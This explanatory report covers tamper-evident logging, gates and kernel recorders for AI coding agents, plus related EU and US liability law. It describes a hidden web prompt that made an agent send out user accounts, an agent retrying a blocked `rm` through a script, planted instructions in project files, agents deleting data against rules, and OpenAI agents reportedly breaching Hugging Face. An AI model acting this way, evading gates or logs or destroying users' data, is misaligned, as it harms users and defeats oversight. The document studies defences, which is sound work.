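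A recorder can protect the older part of a log by replacing and erasing its keys. It starts with a secret key k_1, and someone outside the machine keeps a copy. The recorder uses k_1 to calculate a tag, a short code that only someone with the key can produce, for record r_1. It then calculates k_2 = H(k_1), erases k_1 and uses k_2 for the next record, repeating this process for each record. An intruder who breaks in after the deletion record finds only k_3. Since nobody can run the hash function backwards, the intruder cannot recover k_2 or forge a tag for an altered deletion record. The person with the copy of k_1 can recalculate every key and check all the tags.

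Bindschaedler and colleagues trace the protection of records written before a break-in to a 1999 paper by Schneier and Kelsey. Like that paper, they accept that nothing written after the intruder takes full control can be trusted. The scheme suits a break-in better than a dispute with the laptop's owner, because Ana controlled the machine from the beginning and could have copied k_1 before the recorder erased it. An intruder can still delete records from the end unless the outside party knows how many to expect.

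### Copies of the latest fingerprint

Someone outside the machine can supply that number. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an outside witness that periodically stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. Suppose the harness sends "3 records, 2d60" to a witness at 14:03. If ana later rebuilds the chain, it ends in 51f8, which doesn't match. If she cuts off the last record, the log has two records instead of three. If she deletes the whole log, the witness can show that three records existed but not what they contained.

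The two short values reveal nothing about ana's work to the witness, so this protection avoids the privacy problem of storing whole transcripts on a vendor's server. However, it covers only what existed when the copy left the laptop. If ana rebuilds the chain at 14:02:40, the witness receives the false version. The witness also cannot tell a true record from a false one or detect a deletion that the harness never recorded.

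The Agent Flight Recorder groups events into batches to make outside copies cheaper. It hashes the events' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains for the batch. It combines that with the previous batch's fingerprint and publishes the result on a public blockchain. To prove that the deletion belongs to a batch of 100 events, ana needs its record and seven other fingerprints rather than the other 99 records. Each event's content has its own encryption key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

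Using measured transaction sizes and assumed prices, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing once every 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, someone would have up to 100 seconds to change the log before the next copy is published.

The choice of witness matters as much as the price. If the vendor holds the only copy, ana has to trust a company with a stake in the dispute. A timestamping service works if both sides accept it in advance. The main argument for a public blockchain is that it needs no such agreement, but Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties can agree. A vendor could name a timestamping service when ana installs the agent, so a blockchain seems unnecessary for most disputes about a laptop. It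 would be more useful when agents from two companies deal with each other and neither company chose the other's service.

### Recording inside the agent or at a gate

None of this protection helps if the recorder is somewhere it can't capture the action. The easiest place to put a recorder is inside the agent. Halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, can be added to an agent with one line of Python. It writes tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals to a hash-chained file, which anyone can check without the vendor's permission. Kuan told Help Net Security that vendors adopt it because it helps them win customers who ask about security. A person who installs an agent at home lacks a company's leverage to make such a recorder a condition of buying.

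A recorder inside the agent can observe approvals and the context of each decision, but it depends on the software whose actions are in question. Sharif accepts that an agent recording itself could omit or alter its actions without anyone outside noticing. Faults in the agent's code are also common. Nian and colleagues cite an automated scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings. In 64 per cent of these findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. An attacker who can exploit such a fault may be able to interfere with a recorder in the same program.

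Nian and colleagues, who set out the five audit conditions, describe Aegis, a gate that checks a model's tool calls before they run and works with 14 agent frameworks. Aegis extracts the text of each call, scans it for signs of danger and applies the deployer's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, and protects the records with a hash chain and signatures.

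| Test of Aegis | Result |
|---|---|
| Delay over 1,000 calls | 8.3 milliseconds median; 1 per cent took longer than 23.1 |
| 48 curated attacks | Blocked all 48 before they took effect |
| 500 harmless calls | Raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent, or 6 calls |

The delay hardly matters when the model takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The attack result is less informative, because a gate that missed 6 per cent of attacks would still block all 48 in a random sample about one time in twenty. The attacks were also curated, so the result doesn't show how the gate would do against someone who had studied it. An agent that made 300 similar calls in a session would trigger three or four false alarms, which could become tiresome.

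A gate is useful for evidence mainly because it can record a call that never ran. If Aegis blocks `rm reports/2024.csv` and the agent tries again with a script, the log can contain both attempts. Sharif's format labels each record as written before, during or after the action, because a refusal logged only afterwards does not prove that the gate stopped anything. For actions that change outside data in systems the EU classes as high-risk, the format requires a record of the decision before the action and calls for a record of the result afterwards. A decision without a result might mean that the program crashed while the command was running.

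The Agent Flight Recorder also intercepts tool calls, but it records other safeguards' decisions instead of making its own. Its records have separate fields for the proposed action, the rule check, the approval, the command that ran, its effects, what the agent had read, the software version and any delegation. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the check that had reviewed a destructive command. A keyword search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just the relevant one. They wrote both the attack scenario and the questions, so real investigators might benefit less. Still, Kuan notes that the agent that broke into Hugging Face took roughly 17,600 actions over five days, too many to reconstruct by hand.

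In tests on mostly artificial workloads, the complete recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. Hashing therefore adds so little time that a vendor could hardly reject it as too slow.

### Recording in the kernel

Like a transcript, a gate's log shows that a script started but not which files it deleted. To delete a file, the script sends a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file and network operation. A recorder there can record what programs do after the gate has allowed them to run.

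*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a recorder, built with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. The recorder reads the agent's messages to and from the model where the laptop encrypts or decrypts them. It also records events such as programs starting, files opening and network connections. It links the messages to the events by following the tree of processes that the agent started, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and matching names and commands in the reply with those in the events. A second model then checks the linked record for suspicious behaviour.

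In one test, a project's instructions directed a coding agent to a web page where a hidden prompt made it send the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. AgentSight also identified an agent that kept repeating the same failed web search. These demonstrations do not show how often AgentSight would miss an attack or link the wrong events. It slowed Claude Code by 3.4, 4.9 and 0.4 per cent on three ordinary programming tasks.

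AgentSight loses track of actions that happen later and outside the agent's family of processes. For example, an agent might write a script and schedule it to run an hour later. By then the time window has closed, and because the agent did not start the system's scheduler, which runs the script, no parent process connects the script to the agent.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling whatever the agent touches. When the agent sends an independent new prompt to the model, the kernel recorder assigns it a number. Processes that the agent starts inherit the number, and so do the files they write. Any other process that later opens or runs one of those files takes on the number and passes it to its own files and network connections. When the scheduler runs the script an hour later, the number therefore still leads back to the exchange with the model that produced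 the script.

Bao and colleagues tried this on a scheduled script that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. AgentLoupe traced the later network connection back to the original request. In their other case, an agent wrote a hostile instruction into a project file, and a separate session later read and followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. An investigator needs this kind of link when the instruction to delete a report came from a note that somebody else's agent left.

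Bao and colleagues also measured both recorders on the same machine, averaging five runs with Claude Code:

| Task | Slowdown with AgentSight | Slowdown with AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code project | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Small differences here may be chance, because the model does not take the same number of steps each time.

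A bigger concern is that labels can spread too far. If ana opens a file the agent wrote, her text editor takes on the agent's label, and the next file she saves may carry it too. An investigator could then blame the agent for something ana did. AgentLoupe has limits meant to prevent this, including labels that expire, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it labels too much or too little. The operations they list include opening and writing files but not deleting them. AgentLoupe would record the start of an `rm` command, but it might need another probe to catch a script that deletes a file directly. The labels are in the kernel's memory, so restarting the laptop would presumably clear them.

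A kernel recorder runs outside the agent, but the laptop's administrator can still control it. Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries they monitor "tamper-proof", which is too strong when ana is the administrator, because she could stop the recorder before deleting the file or edit its output afterwards. Neither AgentSight nor AgentLoupe describes a hash chain or signature for its own log.

### Working out who wrote what without a log

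Sometimes the only surviving record is the text that a group of agents produced. Nian and colleagues report experiments with implicit execution tracing, which marks this text as the agents write it. The method slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, leaving a statistical pattern. An auditor with the keys can later slide a window along the text, look for the points where the pattern changes, and work out which agent wrote each part.

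The experiments used groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of tokens, the small units of text that models produce, to the right agent. It also recovered most of the order in which one agent's text followed another's, with similarity scores of 0.912 to 0.949 out of 1. In a test with all agent names removed, it scored only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent for identifying agents, while the methods it was compared with scored 0 to 4.2 per cent. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time. The other methods' much lower scores suggest that scoring well on this test is harder than picking one agent from the group, but the result is still too weak to support an accusation.

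The method identifies which agent wrote a text from a pattern in the words. The text lacks the fields needed to check a rule, such as whether a person approved a command or whether a second command followed a refusal. A passage that reads "I deleted the 2024 report" may come from a particular agent and still be false. The pattern cannot restore an altered record because it does not preserve a copy of the original. The vendor or model provider must add the pattern when the model produces the text, so the method cannot help if nobody set it up before the incident. On ana's laptop, there was only one agent, so knowing which agent wrote the text would not help establish what happened.

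### Which record supports which claim

A vendor that says it has a "tamper-evident audit trail" may be making one of several claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Best support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "This record is unchanged" | A hash chain whose latest fingerprint a neutral party holds | Someone changed it before the copy left, or it was false from the start |
| "This command ran" | A kernel record of the program starting, matched with the tool call | The command ran but did not have the expected effect |
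| "This list is complete" | Numbered records from an independent recorder, with an outside count | The action took a route the recorder does not cover |
| "This person approved it" | A record at the prompt or gate, signed with a key only that person can use | The person did not read what they approved |

The hardest claim to support is that a record is complete. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent recorders at every point where an agent calls a model or tool, sends a message, writes to memory or delegates work. Each recorder numbers its entries consecutively, so if entry 17 is followed by entry 19, an auditor knows that one is missing, even if the remaining text looks normal. This works only for actions that pass through a recorder. *HANSARD* presents a design and does not yet show how well it works in practice.

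Their most practical idea, which would cost a vendor almost nothing, is a statement, signed before the agent starts, of which routes the system records and which it does not. If the statement lists file deletions as unrecorded, a deletion missing from the record is no sign of tampering. If it lists them as recorded, the vendor or deployer has to explain the gap.

Some processors can produce a signed report that the program they are running exactly matches a published version. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gate on such a processor, so that an outsider could check that nobody had disabled its recording. They leave this for future work, and any action that bypassed the gate would still be missing from the record.

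The kernel may detect a keypress, but not whether ana was answering a prompt to approve `rm reports/2024.csv`. The Agent Flight Recorder has fields for the approver, the time and the prompt shown, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that in real use the approval should carry a signature tied to the exact action. For example, ana might confirm a deletion on her phone, which would sign the command with a key stored there. Neither the agent nor malware on the laptop could then supply the approval. Users would tire of doing this for every command, so it makes sense only for a few dangerous ones.

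### Proposed shared formats

Investigators now have to learn each vendor's log format, and those formats change. Several people have submitted drafts proposing common formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and publication does not mean the IETF endorses it. A draft expires after six months unless renewed or replaced.

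Agent Audit Trail is one of these. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, published it in March 2026 and revised it in August. The revision expires on 19 February 2027. Sharif writes that it is meant to become a standard, but the IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual draft that no working group has adopted. A vendor that follows it can claim to use a published proposal, but not an IETF standard.

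The format requires a hash chain but makes signatures optional. It has many fields, but they would help less in ana's case than a reader might expect. To protect privacy, the format stores a fingerprint of a command's parameters instead of the parameters themselves. An auditor who suspects `rm reports/2024.csv` can test that guess against the fingerprint, but an auditor with no guess learns only that the agent used a shell. Sharif allows vendors to keep the original data in a separate system, which would need its own protection. No mandatory field records a person's approval, although an optional one records when a person overrode the agent.

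Sharif also provides for erasing personal data. The operator replaces the record with a marker that keeps its time, type and original fingerprint, and the checking program accepts the resulting break in the chain. Privacy law probably requires something like this. But the arrangement also gives whoever controls the log a permitted way to remove the content of an awkward record, though not to hide that the record existed.

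*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for whole transcripts, including messages, tool calls, results and any available reasoning. It could hold the actual `rm` command and the note the agent had read. A signature cannot prove that the transcript matches what the agent did, because the harness may have left out a command or reported a false result before anyone signed it. Slides about the format for an IETF meeting in March 2026 nevertheless included the promise "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

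In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on auditing agents (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The group would have developed common records and a way to link them across companies' systems. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. The work continues as individual drafts, including Kühlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), which they revised in September.

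In their design, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier that travels with every request. They argue that an agent's record of its own actions can be useful but is not enough to give a third party proof that the agent's side cannot deny. At PocketOS, such an identifier could have linked the deletion in Railway's log to one session in Cursor. But the agent used `curl`, so its request would have gone through without the identifier unless a gate outside the agent added it or Railway refused requests without one.

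## Product safety and liability law in the European Union and the United States

Vendors can ignore all of these proposed formats because IETF drafts are not binding, but they must follow any legislation that applies to them. Three EU laws cover logging, default settings and compensation for defective software. In the United States, someone whose files an agent had deleted would rely mostly on older rules about defective products, which vary by state. Few of these rules were written for coding agents on laptops, and some do not cover them.

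| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach a coding agent on a laptop? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: logging and keeping logs | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Usually not, because coding is not a high-risk use |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Applies since 11 September 2026 | Yes, if the vendor supplies it commercially |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: secure defaults and activity records | Applies from 11 December 2027 | Yes, on the same condition |
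| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Yes, but only for private individuals' losses |
| US claims for defective design and failure to warn | Available under state law | Possibly; the treatment of software and lost data is unsettled |
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, and it binds users as well as vendors |
| The FTC chairman's position on "rogue" agents | A public statement, not a rule | Only as a sign of how the agency may act |
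| Suits over attacks by OpenAI's agents | Filed in September and November 2026 | Only by analogy, since OpenAI was testing the agents itself |

### The AI Act's logging duties

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, support the provider's monitoring after sale and let the deployer monitor how the system operates. The provider, as the Act defines it, is the company that develops or brands the system. For a local agent, this is normally the vendor.

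The article requires specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that matched and the people who checked the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a set of draft compliance notes, wrongly presents a similar list as the minimum for every high-risk system. The list would also do little to show how a file came to be deleted, because it does not include commands or approvals.

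*Article 12* of the EU AI Act leaves open how much a log must show about human oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not meet the requirement when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over delegation or from oversight that nobody exercised. Article 12's stated purposes support that reading, but its wording does not clearly require it.

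The duty to keep logs is narrower than the duty to make them. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 limits deployers' duty to keep logs in the same way. A transcript in ana's home folder is not under the vendor's control. If her employer manages the laptop, the employer probably has to keep it. If she uses the agent at home for private purposes, she is not a deployer under the Act, so nobody has to keep it. A copy on the vendor's own servers would be under the vendor's control, so the Act gives vendors a small reason to leave records on the customer's disk.

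These duties cover only high-risk systems, so they do not yet apply to most coding agents. A system is high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product, such as a lift, or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The list includes recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing, but not writing software or tidying folders. The intended purpose is set by the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents, so an agent sold for general coding will normally fall outside the list.

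If a customer sets up a general agent to rank job applicants, it moves the agent into a high-risk use and may itself take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The customer would then have to ensure that the agent keeps suitable logs, even though another company designed the harness.

Even high-risk systems have more time to comply than the original Act gave them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date for those duties as 2 December 2027. The logging requirement in *Article 12* does not apply to vendors of those systems until then.

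### Secure defaults and activity records

The Cyber Resilience Act covers a coding agent whatever the customer uses it for. It applies to hardware and software supplied in the course of business that can connect to a device or network. It treats remote processing as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for the processing and the product needs it to work. When one company supplies both the harness and the model, its servers may therefore count as part of the product.

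Only the reporting duties apply so far. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that they began on 11 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw or that a severe security incident has occurred, and a full notification within 72 hours. A vendor would have to report a flaw in its harness that an attacker used to take over agents. A mistaken deletion with no attacker involved is not an exploited flaw, and it would probably count as a severe security incident only if it exposed a failure in the product's security.

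The design duties, in Annex I of the Act, apply from 11 December 2027. They require products to have a "secure by default configuration". A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product, but not for an ordinary download. The Act does not list which settings are secure, so the manufacturer has to justify its choice in a written risk assessment.

Claude Code would be a difficult case because by default it relies on a classifier and leaves its sandbox off. Anthropic could cite its evidence that the classifier outperforms people. A regulator could reply that Codex already combines a default sandbox with automatic review. OpenAI, however, would have to justify letting sandboxed commands read most of the disk.

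Annex I also requires products to record and monitor "relevant internal activity, including the access to or modification of data, services or functions". This fits ana's case much better than *Article 12* does, because deleting a file modifies data. The requirement applies where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes it relevant, and it would be hard to argue that a log of file changes is irrelevant for a program that runs commands on a user's behalf. But the requirement concerns security information, and does not expressly cover the user's prompt, the approval or the text the model had read. It also does not specify how long the record must be kept.

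The user must be able to opt out of the recording. This protects people who do not want a permanent record of their work, but a customer who turned off the log cannot easily blame the vendor for its absence. Opting out should require a deliberate choice by the user. Neither a command run by the agent nor a downloaded project's settings file should be able to turn off the required record. Such a file can turn off Claude Code's telemetry, and if it could also turn off the required record, a stranger could opt out on ana's behalf.

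National authorities enforce the Act, and fines for breaching these requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines do not go to Ana, who would seek compensation under the Product Liability Directive, where a breach of the safety rules can help her prove her claim.

### Software as a defective product

The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* traces the EU's product liability rules to 1985. The new version, Directive 2024/2853, expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on the user's machine or on a server. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that this strict liability also applies to a company that sells an agent under its own brand.

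Each member state has until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date. A product that the vendor substantially modifies counts as a new product from the day of the modification. A claimant might therefore rely on the new rules for a self-updating agent installed earlier, if an update after that date substantially modified it.

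The directive counts deleted files as damage, which is a major change for software. A recital gives the example of files deleted from a hard drive and counts the cost of restoring them as part of the loss. But only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also used it privately. The founder of PocketOS therefore could not have used the directive to recover his company's losses. It also does not cover purely financial loss, which ActuIA notes includes money that an agent loses for its user. A user who can restore the files from a backup free of charge has no loss of data to claim for.

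A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers its design, instructions, warnings and foreseeable use, its ability to learn, and the effect of other products it is likely to work with. A vendor that offers an option for unattended runs would struggle to argue that such use was unforeseeable. A recital states that a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so Anthropic's notice that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" would not by itself decide whether the product is defective.

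The maker of a remote model can share liability with the agent's vendor, because the EU Product Liability Directive counts a digital service as a component if the product needs it to work. The vendor is responsible for components that it built in or agreed to, but not for those it merely allowed users to connect. If a user connected the agent to a model they had found themselves, the agent's vendor could plausibly deny responsibility for that model.

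### What the presumption of defect does to record-keeping

Ana will rarely be able to inspect the classifier, the vendor's test results or its reports of similar deletions. Under Article 9 of the directive, she can ask a court to order their disclosure once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order covers relevant evidence at the vendor's disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

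If the vendor fails to comply, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the vendor can rebut that presumption. Ana must still prove her damage and, normally, that the defect caused it. But the court presumes causation when the damage is of a kind that typically follows from the defect.

The phrase "at its disposal" makes the effect on record-keeping less straightforward than it first appears.

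| The vendor's position | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| It has a record and discloses it | No presumption; the record helps whichever side it supports |
| It has a record and withholds it | The court presumes a defect, which the vendor may rebut |
| It never made a record | No presumption for withholding, but possibly one for failing to build in a log the law required |
| Only ana's disk has the record | The vendor has nothing to withhold, and the court can order ana to disclose it |
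| It deleted the record on schedule before any dispute | Probably no presumption for withholding; national rules on lost evidence may apply |

A vendor that keeps detailed records and refuses to produce them is in a worse position than one that never kept any. On its own, the disclosure rule could therefore encourage vendors to record little or to leave all records on the customer's disk.

However, Article 10 also presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, and a recital expressly includes products that lack a legally required means of logging. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's recording rule applies in December 2027, Ana could argue that an agent with no usable record of file changes was defective for that reason. The vendor would reply that the rule exists to reveal attacks, not to explain a model's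 mistakes. Courts have not yet decided the question. Before December 2027, she could make this argument only if another law required a log, and there may be no such law for an ordinary coding agent.

The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and ana shows that a defect is likely. This rule seems well suited to agents, because rerunning the same request may produce different commands. A vendor without records would then struggle to rebut the presumption, so keeping none is risky even where the law allows it. A log showing that ana had read and approved the exact command could be the vendor's best defence.

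Some evidence is split between the two sides. Codex, for example, leaves encrypted reasoning on the laptop that only OpenAI can read. If ana produced the file, a court could presumably treat the decrypted text as evidence at OpenAI's disposal and order its disclosure, since the recitals allow for documents that a defendant has to compile from what it already has. If OpenAI objected that this would reveal trade secrets, the court could limit who may read the text.

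Ana has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the vendor's identity. Claude Code keeps transcripts on disk for only 30 days by default, so a user who waits a few months may have a valid claim but no record of the run. Even the AI Act's six-month retention period would cover only a small part of the time allowed for suing.

### Open-source agents

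An open licence does not by itself exempt an agent from these EU laws. Coverage under the two that matter most for a coding agent depends on whether someone supplies the agent in the course of business.

The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to free and open-source software that its developers supply without commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an agent and earns nothing from it has no duty under the Act to ship secure defaults or an activity log. But giving away a harness in order to sell access to a model is also commercial activity, and OpenAI seems to do this with its open-source command-line version of Codex.

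A foundation or similar organisation that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use can be a "steward". A steward has lighter duties: a security policy, cooperation with the authorities and some reporting. Authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act. If such a foundation maintained a popular personal assistant such as OpenClaw, the design duties in Annex I would not apply to the foundation, but they would apply to a company that sold a product built on the same code.

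The Product Liability Directive similarly excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for the resulting defects. By contrast, the AI Act exempts systems released under open-source licences unless someone supplies them as high-risk systems or they fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

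A user of a volunteer's agent may therefore have nobody to sue under the directive. This is defensible, because strict liability would drive many volunteers away and users can read the code. But few people who install an assistant read its code, and a deletion harms them just as much. Even without a legal duty, a volunteer could adopt the simplest protections, such as making the agent refuse irreversible deletions when it runs unattended.

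### Defective design in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Product Liability Directive. Under most states' laws, a claimant can argue that a product's design was defective because a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A separate claim, for failure to warn, covers missing or inadequate instructions about a danger. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which reports an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, lists product claims among the likely legal routes for people harmed by agents.

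Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product because the traditional definition covers tangible goods, but that is changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character Technologies' chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* summarises a suit that Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI after their son's suicide, alleging defective design and failure to warn. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among Florida's claims.

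These cases are relevant to local agents only by analogy, since they concern conversations and harm to people. Deleted files are easier to fit into product law in one respect, because the command that erases them is an action, which the vendor could not readily defend as protected speech.

A claim under American law is harder in another respect, because many states do not allow product claims for purely economic loss, which they leave to contract law. A claimant can usually recover for damage to property other than the product itself, so Ana would argue that her files are other property. The vendor would reply that data is intangible and that its value is economic. American law has no general rule on deleted data comparable to the directive's express one.

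If ana overcomes these obstacles, she could cite other vendors' designs as evidence, such as sandboxes, modes that refuse a risky command when nobody can answer a prompt, or Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit warn that conduct that counts as reasonable care today may look negligent once the industry settles on standards. Either side could use the prompt study and classifier tests that Anthropic published. They show that the company investigated the risk and chose the better of two checks, but also that it knew how often its classifier missed a dangerous command.

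A failure-to-warn claim might apply to Claude Code's acceptEdits mode, which permits `rm` despite its name. Ana would normally have to show that a clearer warning would have changed what she did, which would be difficult if she routinely clicked through warnings.

### The defence that the agent acted on its own

California's AB 316 (now Civil Code section 1714.46) restricts both vendors and users from arguing that nobody told an agent to do what it did. In a case against someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the main provision.

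The law applies directly to local agents. It covers the vendor that built the harness, the model provider and probably Ana, who used the agent. If the agent deletes a client's files and the client sues her in California, she cannot defend herself simply by saying that the agent acted alone.

AB 316 removes one defence but does not create a new ground for suing, so the claimant still has to prove a defect, carelessness or some other wrong. The statute also allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A vendor may still argue that ana ordered the deletion, or that the instruction came from an attacker's note. These arguments depend on where the instruction came from, so records remain as important as before.

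In a case with very different facts, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint alleges that OpenAI tested a research model without the classifiers it uses in production, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. LASST is suing under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws and seeks an injunction, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

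The computer-crime claim requires access that was knowing and without permission. The complaint quotes reasoning in which agents recognised that their conduct was out of scope, but it is not obvious that an agent's knowledge counts as the company's. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST also alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but LASST would still have to prove that the access was knowing.

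California's attorney general filed a separate suit in November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

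In these tests, OpenAI chose the model, removed safeguards and ran the machines. A coding agent's vendor usually controls neither the laptop nor the user's files and instructions, so the argument that it could have prevented the harm is weaker. The argument that it could have foreseen the harm applies better. A vendor that has published an incident log of unwanted deletions cannot credibly claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

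The dispute over records is also relevant to local agents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, describes California's allegation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the state's investigations. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A customer who has lost files worth a few thousand dollars has much less leverage than an attorney general, who can go to court when a company holds nearly all the evidence.

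A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity is closer to ordinary use, because Perplexity's shopping agent logged in to accounts at their owners' request. In March 2026, according to PYMNTS, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against the agent because Amazon had not authorised its access, even though the users had. The case had reached an appeals court by June. It suggests that a vendor cannot always rely on its user's permission when an agent enters someone else's service, although the case concerns unauthorised access rather than deletion.

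### The FTC chairman's position on "rogue" agents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected on 25 September to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that the system had done what it was told. He wants to deal with such cases under the FTC's existing powers.

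The legal part of this position does not depend on the factual part. A company can be responsible for an agent that ignored its instructions if the company gave the agent too much access or made misleading claims about its safety. The factual part also seems too broad. The agent at PocketOS, for instance, apparently broke written safety rules. An audit trail may show both an instruction and an action that does not follow from it.

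Ferguson's record suggests a narrower approach than the remark might imply. Brinsa notes that in 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that a useful product is not unlawful merely because it could be misused. On the same day he supported action against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about its AI's abilities. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in April Ferguson told lawmakers the agency should not become an overarching regulator of AI.

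Advertising is therefore the clearest legal risk for vendors of local agents. A company that promises "guardrails" against destructive commands, or a "tamper-evident" log, needs to be able to support the claim. The ban on deception already applies to such promises, regardless of whether the chairman's views on autonomy are adopted. His remarks are not law, and *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

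### A customer's files disappear overnight

Suppose that in January 2027 Ana installs a new agent on her laptop. One evening she asks it to "tidy up my Documents folder" and leaves it to run unattended overnight. The vendor's default settings let a classifier decide whether commands may run. By morning, the agent has permanently deleted 3,000 private photographs and letters. Ana has no backup, and a recovery firm charges €4,000 to restore them.

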